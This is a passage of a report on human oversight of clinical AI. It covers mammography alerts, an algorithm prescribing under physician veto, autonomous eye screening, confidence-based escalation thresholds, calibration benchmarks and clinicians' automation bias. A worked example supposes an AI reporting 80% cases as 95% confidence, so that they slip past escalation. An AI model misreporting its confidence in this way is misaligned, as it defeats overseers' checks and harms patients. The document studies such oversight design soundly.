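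Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening round. Some were probably dangerous cancers that radiologists caught early, and others may never have needed treatment. The European panel favours early detection as the explanation because most of the extra tumours were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since some small invasive cancers grow very slowly. Following the women through further screening rounds would help settle the question.

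#### What radiologists do when only the AI is suspicious

Unlike MASAI's main results, the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* separates out the cases in which the AI flagged something the radiologist didn't. It covered 463,094 women, and for about 260,000 of them at least one radiologist read the mammogram with AI support. If the radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The radiologist could dismiss the alert or accept it, and accepting it sent the case to a conference of readers, who decided whether to recall the woman.

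| | AI suspicious, radiologist had judged it normal | AI had marked it normal, radiologists sent it to conference |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 3,959 | 8,032 |
| Alerts the radiologist accepted | 1,077 | Not applicable |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

Radiologists dismissed nearly three-quarters of the AI's alerts. Of the women they recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 1% of those they recalled although the AI had marked the mammogram normal. The conference still has reason to consider the radiologists' own suspicions, because they led to 20 cancers that the AI would have missed, though finding each one took about 95 recalls.

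The 2,882 alerts that radiologists dismissed are harder to judge, because the women involved had no further tests and some may have had undetected cancers. A programme using such alerts should check which of these women later developed cancer, to see whether radiologists were dismissing too many.

The German design also lets a single radiologist dismiss the AI's alert about their own reading. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD instead used the AI as a third reader. The radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and if the AI's score passed a set level, the mammogram went to the conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading outperformed the conventional method. Triple reading seems the better design where a programme can handle the extra conferences, because the person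 who may have missed the cancer can't also dismiss the warning.

### The AI acts unless a physician vetoes it

After a transplant of blood-forming cells, the donor's immune cells can attack the patient's organs, which is called graft-versus-host disease. Severe cases can be fatal. A drug called ruxolitinib can help prevent the disease but can also lower the patient's blood counts, so giving it to everyone would expose some patients to that risk without benefit. An algorithm called daGOAT, from a hospital in Tianjin, predicts which patients will develop severe disease.

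The hospital tested the algorithm on 115 patients aged 16 or over. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients* sets out the rules. The algorithm's risk prediction came first and could lead to only three treatments. Patients at high predicted risk took 5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day, those at moderate risk took half that, and those at low risk had only the usual preventive treatment. The drug continued until at least 60 days after the transplant and stopped after day 100. Doctors could halve the dose or stop the drug if certain white blood cells fell very low. The trial excluded pregnant patients and anyone who couldn't tolerate ruxolitinib or take medicine by mouth.

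Accounts of the physicians' role differ slightly. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), LaRocco, Tan and colleagues describe an algorithm that prescribed the drug subject to a physician's veto, and they know of no other published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing. In *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* (2026), Chen and Gale, who both worked on the trial, write that most physicians and patients agreed to let the AI prescribe, although they were free to change or decline its recommendations.

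This difference matters when no physician responds, because the patient then gets the drug under a true veto but not if a physician has to agree first. A system that needs agreement first is decision support whose advice physicians usually take. Chen and Gale add that current rules in most jurisdictions require physicians to ratify an AI's recommendations, which suggests that daGOAT was closer to decision support than the word "autonomous" implies. A hospital setting up a veto should write down which of the two it means.

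Chen and Gale give no count of vetoes, and "most" is too vague to show whether the veto worked as a safeguard. Few vetoes could mean that the algorithm was good or that physicians weren't looking closely. To tell which, a hospital would need to know why physicians declined and how those patients fared. Even then, the trial couldn't show that the algorithm improved care, because it had no control group. Patients whose physicians declined the drug probably differed from the others in ways that affected their outcomes.

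There is still a reasonable case for letting an algorithm decide first. daGOAT tracks more than 140 changing measurements for each patient, more than any physician could weigh mentally. Chen and Gale describe an older study in which cancer specialists said they needed 15 facts about a patient before giving an opinion on a transplant, but their recommendations depended on only three or four. This shows that experts simplify, though it doesn't prove that a model using 140 measurements decides better.

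The physicians' willingness is surprising given how clinicians answer surveys. When LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 American prescribers about AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off, no more than about 5% supported it for new prescriptions, even of low-risk drugs. daGOAT did start patients on a new drug, unlike the AI in Utah's renewal pilots. The power to decline probably explains part of the difference, but the physicians in Tianjin also worked at the hospital that developed the algorithm and may have trusted it more than outsiders would.

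A veto guards only against treatment that the AI wrongly prescribes. If daGOAT wrongly rates a patient as low-risk, it prescribes nothing, so physicians have nothing to veto. Failures to act can be the larger danger, as they were for the language models in the NOHARM study. daGOAT is a different kind of AI, but a hospital relying on vetoes should still show physicians the patients for whom the AI prescribed nothing, and let the physicians start treatment themselves.

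### The AI decides alone within a narrow task

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. Regular screening prevents most of this blindness, but many patients never see an eye specialist. In April 2018 the FDA authorised software called IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic retinopathy in primary care. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any specialty and notes that it is meant to identify people who need a specialist, not to make a final diagnosis.

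A member of the clinic's staff photographs the patient's eyes, and the software gives one of two results. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient should be screened again in 12 months. When the photographs are too poor, the software abstains, giving no result, and the clinic has to retake them or refer the patient.

FDA's 2018 authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, and people previously treated with laser, surgery or injections in the eye. It also excluded pregnant women, because the disease can advance quickly during pregnancy. Many of these patients need an eye specialist whatever the software finds, and for others a year is too long to wait. The software can't detect from a photograph that a patient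 is pregnant or sees floaters, so the clinic's staff have to ask. They therefore decide who is suitable for the test, although they have no say in the result.

The referral rule allows a doctor to send a patient to a specialist even after a negative result. A positive result leads to an examination only if somebody books the appointment and the patient goes. A clinic using autonomous screening therefore needs to track each referral until the patient has been examined.

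The main trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites (*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*). The software's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, and it could give a result for 96.1% of patients (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have more than mild retinopathy. At these rates, the software would refer 87 of the 100, and the other 13 would be told to come back in a year. It would also refer about 84 people who didn't need it, so almost half of its referrals would be unnecessary.

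These mistakes are less serious than they sound. A specialist examines everyone the software refers, so a false alarm leads to an extra visit but shouldn't lead to unnecessary treatment. The software detected 97.6% of the people who needed to see a specialist immediately, so the patients it misses mostly have moderate disease. The trial's report cites studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same standard. Those studies involved different patients, but they make it hard to argue that a specialist's examination would always have been safer.

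Results outside the trial have varied more. In a Dutch diabetes service, an updated version had a sensitivity of 91% measured against one grading system and 68% against another, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was only about 62–64%. A negative result was still right at least 97% of the time for referable disease, mainly because few patients there had it. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* found an average sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 92% across ten datasets from prospective studies of various products. A clinic should ask which grading system a vendor's figures rely on and look closely at sensitivity for sight-threatening disease, because a year's delay matters most for those patients.

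Like DERM, autonomous eye screening can send a patient home without a clinician looking at the image. But patients with diabetes return for another test every year, so if the software misses slowly advancing disease, the next test can catch it. A patient whose skin cancer DERM has labelled benign has no scheduled repeat test and may not return until the cancer has grown.

### Letting either side ask for more care

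Some services could use a simpler rule, under which either the AI or the clinician may raise the level of care but neither may lower it alone. ScreenTrustCAD came close to this. The AI or either radiologist could send a mammogram to the conference by flagging it as suspicious, and the others could not block it.

Acting whenever either side sees disease works best when missing a disease is much worse than a false alarm. In the earlier worked example, this rule did much less harm than always following the AI. If the two mistakes had been equally bad, it would have done more harm, 50 units against 30. The two rules do equal harm when a missed disease is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is probably well above that for breast screening, but may be below it for small thyroid nodules.

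A hospital also has to define what counts as more care. A second reading, a blood test or a referral usually does. Drug treatment often doesn't, because it replaces one risk with another. In the lung-clot case, neither Dr Parker nor the AI was clearly recommending more care. Ruxolitinib raises the same problem. The rule should therefore let either side require another look at the patient, but not start a risky treatment over the other's objection.

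Second reviews can also create too much work. During the first AI Consult study, Penda had about 660 eligible visits a day. If 20% of them ended with an unresolved red warning, a second clinician reviewing them all would have about 130 cases a day. Penda could reserve second reviews for the most dangerous warnings, such as low oxygen in an infant, and leave the rest to the clinician in the room.

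Applied strictly, the rule would forbid both MASAI's sorting and DERM's discharges, because in each the AI alone reduces how many clinicians look at a case. Breast screening would then lose a method that let radiologists do 44% less reading and find more cancers. A sensible exception would let the AI reduce scrutiny once a trial has compared the lighter check with the full one and found that patients did no worse. MASAI meets that test, while DERM still has only conditional approval.

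### Matching the arrangement to the decision

The table lists the conditions that suit each arrangement. When a decision meets some conditions in a row but not others, the consequences of an error should usually count most.

| Arrangement | Reversibility | Time available | Verifiability | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI warns, clinician decides | Suits steps that are hard to undo, if the warning comes first | Minutes, with the patient present | The clinician can examine or test the patient at once | Can be high, if managers check that clinicians read the warnings |
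| A further reader or panel settles it | A recall is easy to correct, but a wrong all-clear is not | Days | Several experts can judge the same image, and later tests can confirm a cancer | High for a missed case, lower for a false alarm |
| AI acts unless vetoed | Clinicians must be able to stop or reduce the treatment before it does lasting harm | Long enough for a clinician to see the decision and object | Follow-up must show how patients did after a veto and without one | Moderate, and similar whether the AI acts wrongly or fails to act |
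| AI decides alone | A repeat test or an easy way back corrects most mistakes | Months, for patients who are cleared | An accepted standard exists, and the clinic can recheck a sample | Low for each mistake, after excluding high-risk patients |
| Either may raise care, neither may lower it alone | The extra step is easy to undo, such as a test or a second reading | Enough for the extra step | The extra step can show who was right | A missed case is much worse than a false alarm |

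## Designing escalation: triggers, thresholds, routes and time limits

In Henderson, the dispute over fluids reached a physician only because one happened to overhear it. With a planned escalation route, the hospital decides in advance which cases go to someone else, who receives them, what that person sees, how soon they must answer and what happens to the patient until they do.

Suppose an AI renews repeat prescriptions by itself unless something triggers escalation. Designing this hypothetical service would involve most of the choices that a real one raises.

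### What should trigger escalation

Low confidence is the obvious trigger for escalation, but it only works if the AI's confidence falls when the AI is likely to be wrong. *AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes a system that checks its own uncertainty, the clinical context and possible ethical problems, then escalates cases itself. The design is still conceptual, and an AI that is confidently wrong may pass its own checks. A hospital therefore also needs triggers that don't depend on the AI's confidence.

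One factor in setting the threshold is how much harm an error would do. If wrongly renewing a blood thinner does 50 times as much harm as wrongly renewing a hay fever tablet, a 1% chance of error with the blood thinner is as bad as a 50% chance with the tablet. The hospital can set a stricter threshold for dangerous drugs or send all renewals of them to a clinician.

Another trigger is a patient unlike those the AI learned from. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe COMPOSER, a sepsis model that labels such patients "indeterminate" instead of giving a prediction. The label also covers patients with missing or wrong data. Using the label reduces false alarms, but unless someone sees it, an unusual patient gets no warning.

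Sometimes the AI only needs one more fact, such as a recent blood pressure reading, and asking for it saves a clinician's time. Models differ greatly in when they ask. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models the same 200 sets of facts from synthetic cases and let each model diagnose, ask for more information or hand over to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions for 137 of the sets. When the models had all the available facts, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more half the time, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis 92% of the time. The hospital should therefore list the facts each decision requires rather than leave that to the model.

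Disagreement should also trigger escalation. In the renewal service, no clinician decides before the AI does, so the objection will usually come from the pharmacist who receives the prescription.

Finally, patients should be able to ask for a person. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had physicians watch live while 100 patients described their symptoms to a Google system called AMIE. The physicians had to stop the chat if the patient asked, if the AI caused serious distress, if the conversation might lead to clinical harm, or if anyone seemed at immediate risk. It's reassuring that they never had to, but clinic staff had already excluded emergencies and mental health complaints. The study was also small. Even if 3% of chats needed stopping, about one in 20 studies of this size would see none.

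### Who answers, what they see and what happens meanwhile

The table gives a possible plan for the renewal service. The time limits are illustrative, and clinicians would have to set them for each drug.

| Trigger | Who receives the case | What they see | Answer due | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The clinic's pharmacist or prescriber | The options and the reason for doubt | Two days before the patient's supply runs out | The patient continues the current supply |
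| Unfamiliar patient | A prescriber who knows the patient or the condition | The record and what is unusual, with no recommendation | As above | As above |
| Dangerous symptom | The physician on duty | The symptom, drug, dose and latest tests | 15 minutes | No renewal, and the patient is told how to get emergency care |
| Pharmacist objects | The prescriber | The AI's reasons and the pharmacist's | Same day | The pharmacist holds the prescription, or supplies a few days' doses if stopping is riskier and the law allows it |
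| Patient asks for a person | The clinician on duty | The patient's own words | Same day | The AI takes no further action |

The safe action is the one that does least harm if either side is wrong. Suddenly stopping an epilepsy drug can cause seizures, so giving the patient a short supply may be safer than refusing. If nobody answers in time, the case should pass automatically to a named second person, and the lack of a reply shouldn't count as approval.

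The person who receives the case needs enough information to disagree. Scientific American reports that at UC Davis Health in California, a chest sensor called BioButton alerted nurses to changes in vital signs, but one nurse called the alerts vague. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year, saying it had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

### Setting the confidence threshold

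Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewal requests. It is 99% confident about 800 of them, 95% confident about 150 and 80% confident about 50. If it is perfectly calibrated, it will make on average 8 errors in the first group, 7.5 in the next and 10 in the last, or 25.5 in all.

| | Escalate below 90% | Escalate below 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to clinicians | 50 | 200 |
| Errors among those requests | 10 | 17.5 |
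| Errors left if clinicians catch all of them | 15.5 | 8 |
| Errors left if clinicians catch 70% | 18.5 | 13.25 |
| Errors left if the AI reports the 80% cases as 95% and clinicians catch all they see | 25.5 | 8 |
| Errors left with both problems | 25.5 | 13.25 |

The stricter threshold leaves fewer errors but requires much more work. Clinicians find an error in one of every five requests below 90%, but in only one of every 20 of the 150 requests that the stricter threshold adds.

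If the AI reports the 80% cases as 95%, the 90% threshold escalates nothing and all 25.5 errors take effect. The 97% threshold still sends every case labelled 95% to a clinician. But if the AI reported the 80% cases as 99%, the 97% threshold would escalate only the 150 true 95% cases, and 18 errors would remain even if clinicians caught every error in the cases they saw.

Clinicians also miss errors, partly because of automation bias and lack of time. If they catch 70% and add none of their own, the stricter threshold still leaves fewer errors than the looser one. But if they also wrongly change 5% of the correct AI decisions that they review, they add 2 errors with the 90% threshold, leaving 20.5, and about 9 with the 97% threshold, leaving 22.4. The additional 150 reviews reduce total errors only if clinicians wrongly change fewer than about 3.7% of the correct decisions they see. A hospital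 that sets its threshold as high as possible could therefore make care worse.

#### Whether the stated confidence is reliable

The same 90% confidence threshold can let through many more errors with one model than with another. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 "decision models", which choose among fixed options and give a probability for each, on 1,273 medical exam questions. Among answers with a stated probability of at least 90%, the error rate ranged from 1.7% to 12.8% across models. JEV and Solar Decide both averaged about 98% confidence on these answers, but JEV was right 98% of the time and Solar Decide 89%.

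The threshold worked well for JEV. It would have escalated 396 questions, including 134 of the 149 that the model got wrong. The results may be worse in a clinic, because real cases don't come with four answer options.

The same case can also get a different probability on another run. Over three runs, JEV's probability for its chosen answer stayed the same for only 45% of questions. The average change between runs was about 1.5 percentage points, which matters only near the threshold, where the same request could go to a clinician one day and be approved the next. The service should therefore record the probability it acted on and prevent staff from repeatedly rerunning a case to get it approved.

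General language models usually give a confidence rating as part of the answer, and that rating can be badly wrong. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a Mistral model was right on about half of the medical questions, but its confidence ratings were nearly 100%. GPT-5's ratings were slightly too low. No model's ratings fell much when the question contained stronger signs of uncertainty.

Buying the most accurate or newest model doesn't solve this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 general questions, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Five models scored worse than someone who guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence, and one of the most recent models scored worst. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that accurate medical models often answered when they should have abstained.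 Adding an explicit option to abstain helped much more than using a larger model or better prompts.

Newer models have overtaken, or soon will overtake, the ones used in all these studies, so a hospital should measure calibration itself during the silent trial. It can count how often the AI was right in each band of stated confidence and use those accuracy rates to set the threshold. In the worked example, an AI that labelled the 80% cases as 95% would have 200 cases in its 95% band. The hospital would expect 10 errors among them but find 17 or 18, enough to suspect a problem.

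### When the AI lacks knowledge and when the case is ambiguous

Two kinds of uncertainty can produce the same 60% confidence in an AI's output but require different help. Epistemic uncertainty can arise when the AI's training data included too few patients like the current one, and more data can reduce it. When several treatments are reasonable and the evidence doesn't favour one, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

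If two blood pressure drugs suit a patient equally well, the screen should show both, with their advantages and side effects, so that the prescriber and patient can choose. If the patient has a rare metabolic disease that hardly appears in the AI's training data, the AI has no tested basis for recommending anything. The screen should show the patient's data, highlight what is unusual and make no recommendation, because automation bias could lead the prescriber to accept a guess. The case should also go to someone who knows the disease.

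Prescribers mostly share this view. LaRocco and colleagues described both kinds of case to the 136 prescribers they surveyed, without using the technical names. When several drugs were defensible, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical data. When the AI had rarely seen such patients, 46.9% wanted only the data and 36.9% wanted the options. About 60% said the two situations needed fundamentally different approaches, while 23% would treat them the same.

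The system can't always distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, and according to the paper, real patients often involve both. A separate check for unfamiliar patients, like COMPOSER's, is probably more useful than inferring both from one confidence figure.

Hiding the recommendation also has a drawback. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. For some clinicians, the AI hid the predictions most likely to be wrong and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

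| On the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong | No AI | AI's predictions shown | AI's predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians withheld | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding wrong predictions was better than showing them, mainly because clinicians gave fewer unneeded treatments. But they withheld needed treatment more often than clinicians with no AI, as though a blank in place of a prediction meant the patient didn't have the condition, even though each of them had confirmed before starting that a blank was not an opinion. The problem appeared mostly in clinicians who had never used decision support.

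An explanatory message is therefore not enough. The screen could require the clinician to record a decision about every condition the AI left blank, though nobody seems to have tested whether that would help.

### What prescribers want from an AI that prescribes

LaRocco and colleagues argue that an AI shouldn't prescribe by itself unless it has calibrated escalation, reports the type of uncertainty to clinicians and shows its reasoning for each decision. They surveyed prescribers about these safeguards, three-quarters of them physicians and most of the others nurse practitioners. Refilling low-risk drugs was the only use that had much support without a clinician's sign-off, with 23.5% of respondents supporting it for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them.

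When asked about calibrated escalation, 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without it. People who would refuse either way had no answer of their own and some probably chose this one, so the figure doesn't measure how many would permit AI to prescribe with calibrated escalation.

Respondents also compared the safety of two AI agents with that of an agent that never escalates, on a five-point scale where 3 meant "about the same". They gave the agent with calibrated escalation 3.71 and the one with uncalibrated escalation 2.06, so they thought uncalibrated escalation was less safe than none. In the worked example, uncalibrated escalation makes no difference, because 25.5 errors get through with or without it. In practice it could be worse than none if staff are less careful because they expect the AI to flag the hard cases.

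When the survey asked who should set the threshold, no single party won a majority. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies with mixed membership together got 59.5%, and AI companies got 5.3%. Distrust of the companies is reasonable, since a company that sells autonomous AI gains from a low threshold. A hospital short of staff has a similar incentive. A regulator or independent board could sensibly set the minimum, and the hospital could raise it where its own data justify that.

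Survey respondents also rated, from 0 to 5, how responsible each party was for a patient's serious reaction to a drug the AI had prescribed. In all four versions of the story, the average rating for the AI company, regulator and health system was higher than the average for the clinician and patient. But respondents always rated the patient lowest, even though the patient had consented. This pulls down the average for individuals, so the comparison is weaker evidence about clinicians than it seems.

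The gap was smallest when the AI reported low confidence and escalated, and the clinician agreed with it. Clinicians who reviewed an escalated case got 0.16 points less responsibility when the AI reported high confidence than when it reported low confidence. When the AI didn't escalate, its developer got 0.29 points more responsibility if the AI reported high confidence. These differences are small, but they suggest that prescribers accept somewhat more responsibility when they were told about the AI's doubt and had a chance to act on it.

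Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The survey also didn't test whether clinicians would accept responsibility for a case they had only a minute to review, which may be usual in a busy clinic.

#### Whether the safeguards remove the autonomy

LaRocco and colleagues conclude that an AI with all these safeguards "resembles a heavily supervised decision-support tool" more than an autonomous agent. Whether this is true depends on how many cases the AI escalates. In the worked example, it decides 950 of 1,000 requests alone with the 90% threshold and 800 with the 97% threshold. LumineticsCore, the eye-screening software, gave no result for about 4% of patients in its main trial and was autonomous for the rest.

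The claim is much closer to the truth for a weaker model or a harder task. With a 90% threshold on the exam questions, JEV would answer 69% of them alone, but the least accurate decision model would answer only 16%. New prescriptions for patients with several illnesses may well be more like the 16% case.

Showing the AI's reasoning doesn't reduce its autonomy much, because an auditor can read the reasoning after the AI has acted. The AI's developer does lose the power to decide which cases the AI handles alone, but a hospital should want someone else to have that power.

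### When a nurse or pharmacist disagrees with an alert

Most of these safeguards assume that the person who receives the case has the authority to decide it, which nurses and pharmacists often lack. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a 2023 Wall Street Journal report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center. An alert flagged one of her patients as having sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because the software hadn't accounted for his leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection, and the test was negative for sepsis.

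The hospital described its rules differently. It said the protocol was recommended, not required, and that nurses who disagree should use their judgment and contact the physician. It also said it disciplines nurses only for something "blatantly against standards of care".

A blood test can be worthwhile even when sepsis is unlikely, so the negative result doesn't show that the test was a mistake. The bigger problem is that a nurse with strong doubts believed she had to go ahead, because a right to object does little to help the patient if the nurse doesn't know about it.

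Her experience may be common. In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of these, 17% could override the AI, 34% needed permission to and 31% weren't allowed to. A union survey may attract nurses with complaints, so the 24% could be too high.

Evidence also suggests that nurses' worries contain useful information. A system called CONCERN checks nurses' records for signs of worry, such as more frequent checks or a note that a patient "seems off". It can warn of deterioration hours earlier than traditional methods, and a randomised trial found that it reduced deaths, according to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*.

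Hospitals can use nurses' knowledge without letting them make every decision by separating the power to pause a step from the power to cancel an alert or order another treatment. A nurse who thinks a fluid infusion is dangerous needs only the power to pause it and a physician who must answer quickly. A pharmacist needs the same power when an AI renews a drug that looks unsafe.

When the AI blocks a prescription over a drug interaction that the pharmacist considers harmless, pausing doesn't help because the patient is already waiting. The pharmacist needs either a prescriber who can clear the alert by a fixed time or advance permission to clear certain low-risk alerts alone.

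A U.S. Senate bill, the *Right to Override Act* (2025), would give both professions more protection. It would require employers to let any licensed health professional promptly override an AI's output when they judge this right for the patient. It would also ban retaliation, with penalties of up to $76,987 per violation, and require a committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers. The right would apply only within a professional's scope of practice, so a nurse could refuse to follow an alert but couldn't prescribe an alternative.

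The bill would also stop employers from sharing data on how often an identifiable professional overrides the AI. That would protect staff from pressure to comply with the AI, but it might rule out practices like Penda's, where clinicians learned how they ranked against their peers. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) lists no action after October 9, 2025, when two Democratic senators introduced the bill. Like H.R. 238, it will lapse unless this Congress passes it, so for now these rights depend mostly on hospital policy.

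### A sample route for a sepsis alert

UC San Diego Health used the sepsis prediction model COMPOSER in two emergency departments, with an escalation route that started with the nurse (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). When a nurse opened the chart of a high-risk patient, an alert listed the main reasons for the prediction. The nurse could answer that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already in progress or that they would notify a physician immediately, and could message the physician from the same screen. Nurses chose to notify a physician in about 55% of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without answering.

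In the five months after launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with an estimated 11.4% without the alert. The researchers based that estimate on earlier trends rather than a randomised comparison group, and deaths fell clearly at only one of the two hospitals. Still, the results are good enough to make the route worth copying.

If a nurse answered that no infection was suspected, the alert stayed off for eight hours, which needs to change. Nurses will often be right, because earlier work suggested that only about 20% of the model's alerts are for patients with sepsis. But when a nurse is wrong, eight hours is a long time to leave the alert off. The two departments had about 235 alerts a month, or eight a day, so a physician could review every disagreement.

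Speed also matters. The American Medical Association reports that with another sepsis system, TREWS, patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than the others. UC San Diego's standard was to start antibiotics within three hours of sepsis onset. The time limits below are illustrative and leave most of those three hours for tests and treatment.

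1. **At once.** The alert goes to the patient's nurse and shows the readings that raised the score. If the model can't assess the patient, the screen says "not assessed" and the nurse does the ordinary sepsis checks.

2. **Within 10 minutes.** The nurse examines the patient and answers "agree", "disagree", "unsure" or "already being treated". If the nurse doesn't answer, the alert goes to the charge nurse.

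3. **Emergencies.** If the patient has very low blood pressure, new confusion or trouble breathing, the nurse calls the emergency response team immediately, whatever they think of the alert.

4. **Until a physician decides.** The nurse repeats the vital signs and watches the patient closely. Blood tests go ahead unless the nurse has a specific objection. The nurse may pause any step that could harm this patient, such as rapid fluids for someone on dialysis, and the hospital may not punish a pause made in good faith.

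5. **Within 20 minutes of the nurse's answer.** If the nurse agrees, disagrees or is unsure, a physician reviews the patient. The message includes the AI's reasons, the nurse's reasons and anything the record may lack, such as a catheter the nurse has just seen. A pharmacist who objects to an antibiotic or its dose uses the same route.

6. **If the physician doesn't answer.** The system calls a named second physician, who has 10 minutes. After that, the emergency response team comes to the patient.

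7. **If they still disagree.** The physician decides on treatment, but the nurse or pharmacist may ask a senior physician for an immediate second opinion. Urgent treatment that nobody disputes continues in the meantime.

8. **If the physician decides it isn't sepsis.** The nurse checks the patient again after an hour, and the alert returns sooner if the readings get worse.

9. **Afterwards.** The record shows who decided what, when and why. Even this basic information can get lost: Scientific American reports that Hart's patient in Henderson got dopamine instead of fluids, while Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports a slow infusion of fluids. Each month, a group that includes nurses and pharmacists checks how the disputed patients fared and adjusts the alert threshold and time limits.

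## Keeping the clinician's check effective

An escalation route only helps if somebody notices that the AI is wrong. In most services, that is the job of the clinician who reads the AI's output and may override it. Several experiments have tested how well clinicians notice errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice. The results are poor enough that a hospital shouldn't count the power to override as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors its own clinicians catch.

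### The argument against relying on clinicians

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in *The BMJ* in May 2026 that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe. The idea comes from engineering and is meant to provide safety while letting hospitals adopt AI quickly. It assumes that clinicians can look after patients and reliably catch a complex system's errors at the same time, which the team considers fragile. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and they have to judge whether the software's answer suits each patient, often without being able to see how it was reached. Overriding the software also adds work. For example, an endocrinologist has to justify ignoring a flagged thyroid nodule.

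Direct replies are hard to find, but others have addressed the same question. Abulibdeh and colleagues, in a viewpoint quoted in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), agree that time pressure and automation bias often reduce review to cursory approval, and call the result "symbolic rather than substantive". AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, also warns that people don't always review AI output effectively or consistently. The *JAMA* essay that Medical Economics summarised raises the same doubts about human review, but proposes removing the reviewer from some kinds of work.

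Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen would rather fix the clinician's check. According to a summary in Duke Health's *Comment*, their commentary says that clinicians can protect patients if they know the system, have time to assess its output, have authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, adds that regulators and hospitals can do some of the work of governing AI, but much of it falls to the clinician in the room, who presumably knows the patient. So even a hospital that accepts Toro-Tobon's argument will have clinicians reading AI output every day, and has to decide how much to rely on those clinicians.

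### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and 75 minutes to diagnose them. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI answers. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians had access to sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

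*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test whose results the physicians had never received.

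Physicians given sound AI advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on three of their six cases averaged 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages probably understate the effect of the flawed advice, because the second group also had three cases with sound advice and some physicians never consulted the AI. If the cases with flawed advice account for the whole gap in reasoning scores, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

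No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. Hospitals are unlikely to buy an AI that is wrong half the time, but clinicians may have less reason to stay alert when using one that is rarely wrong.

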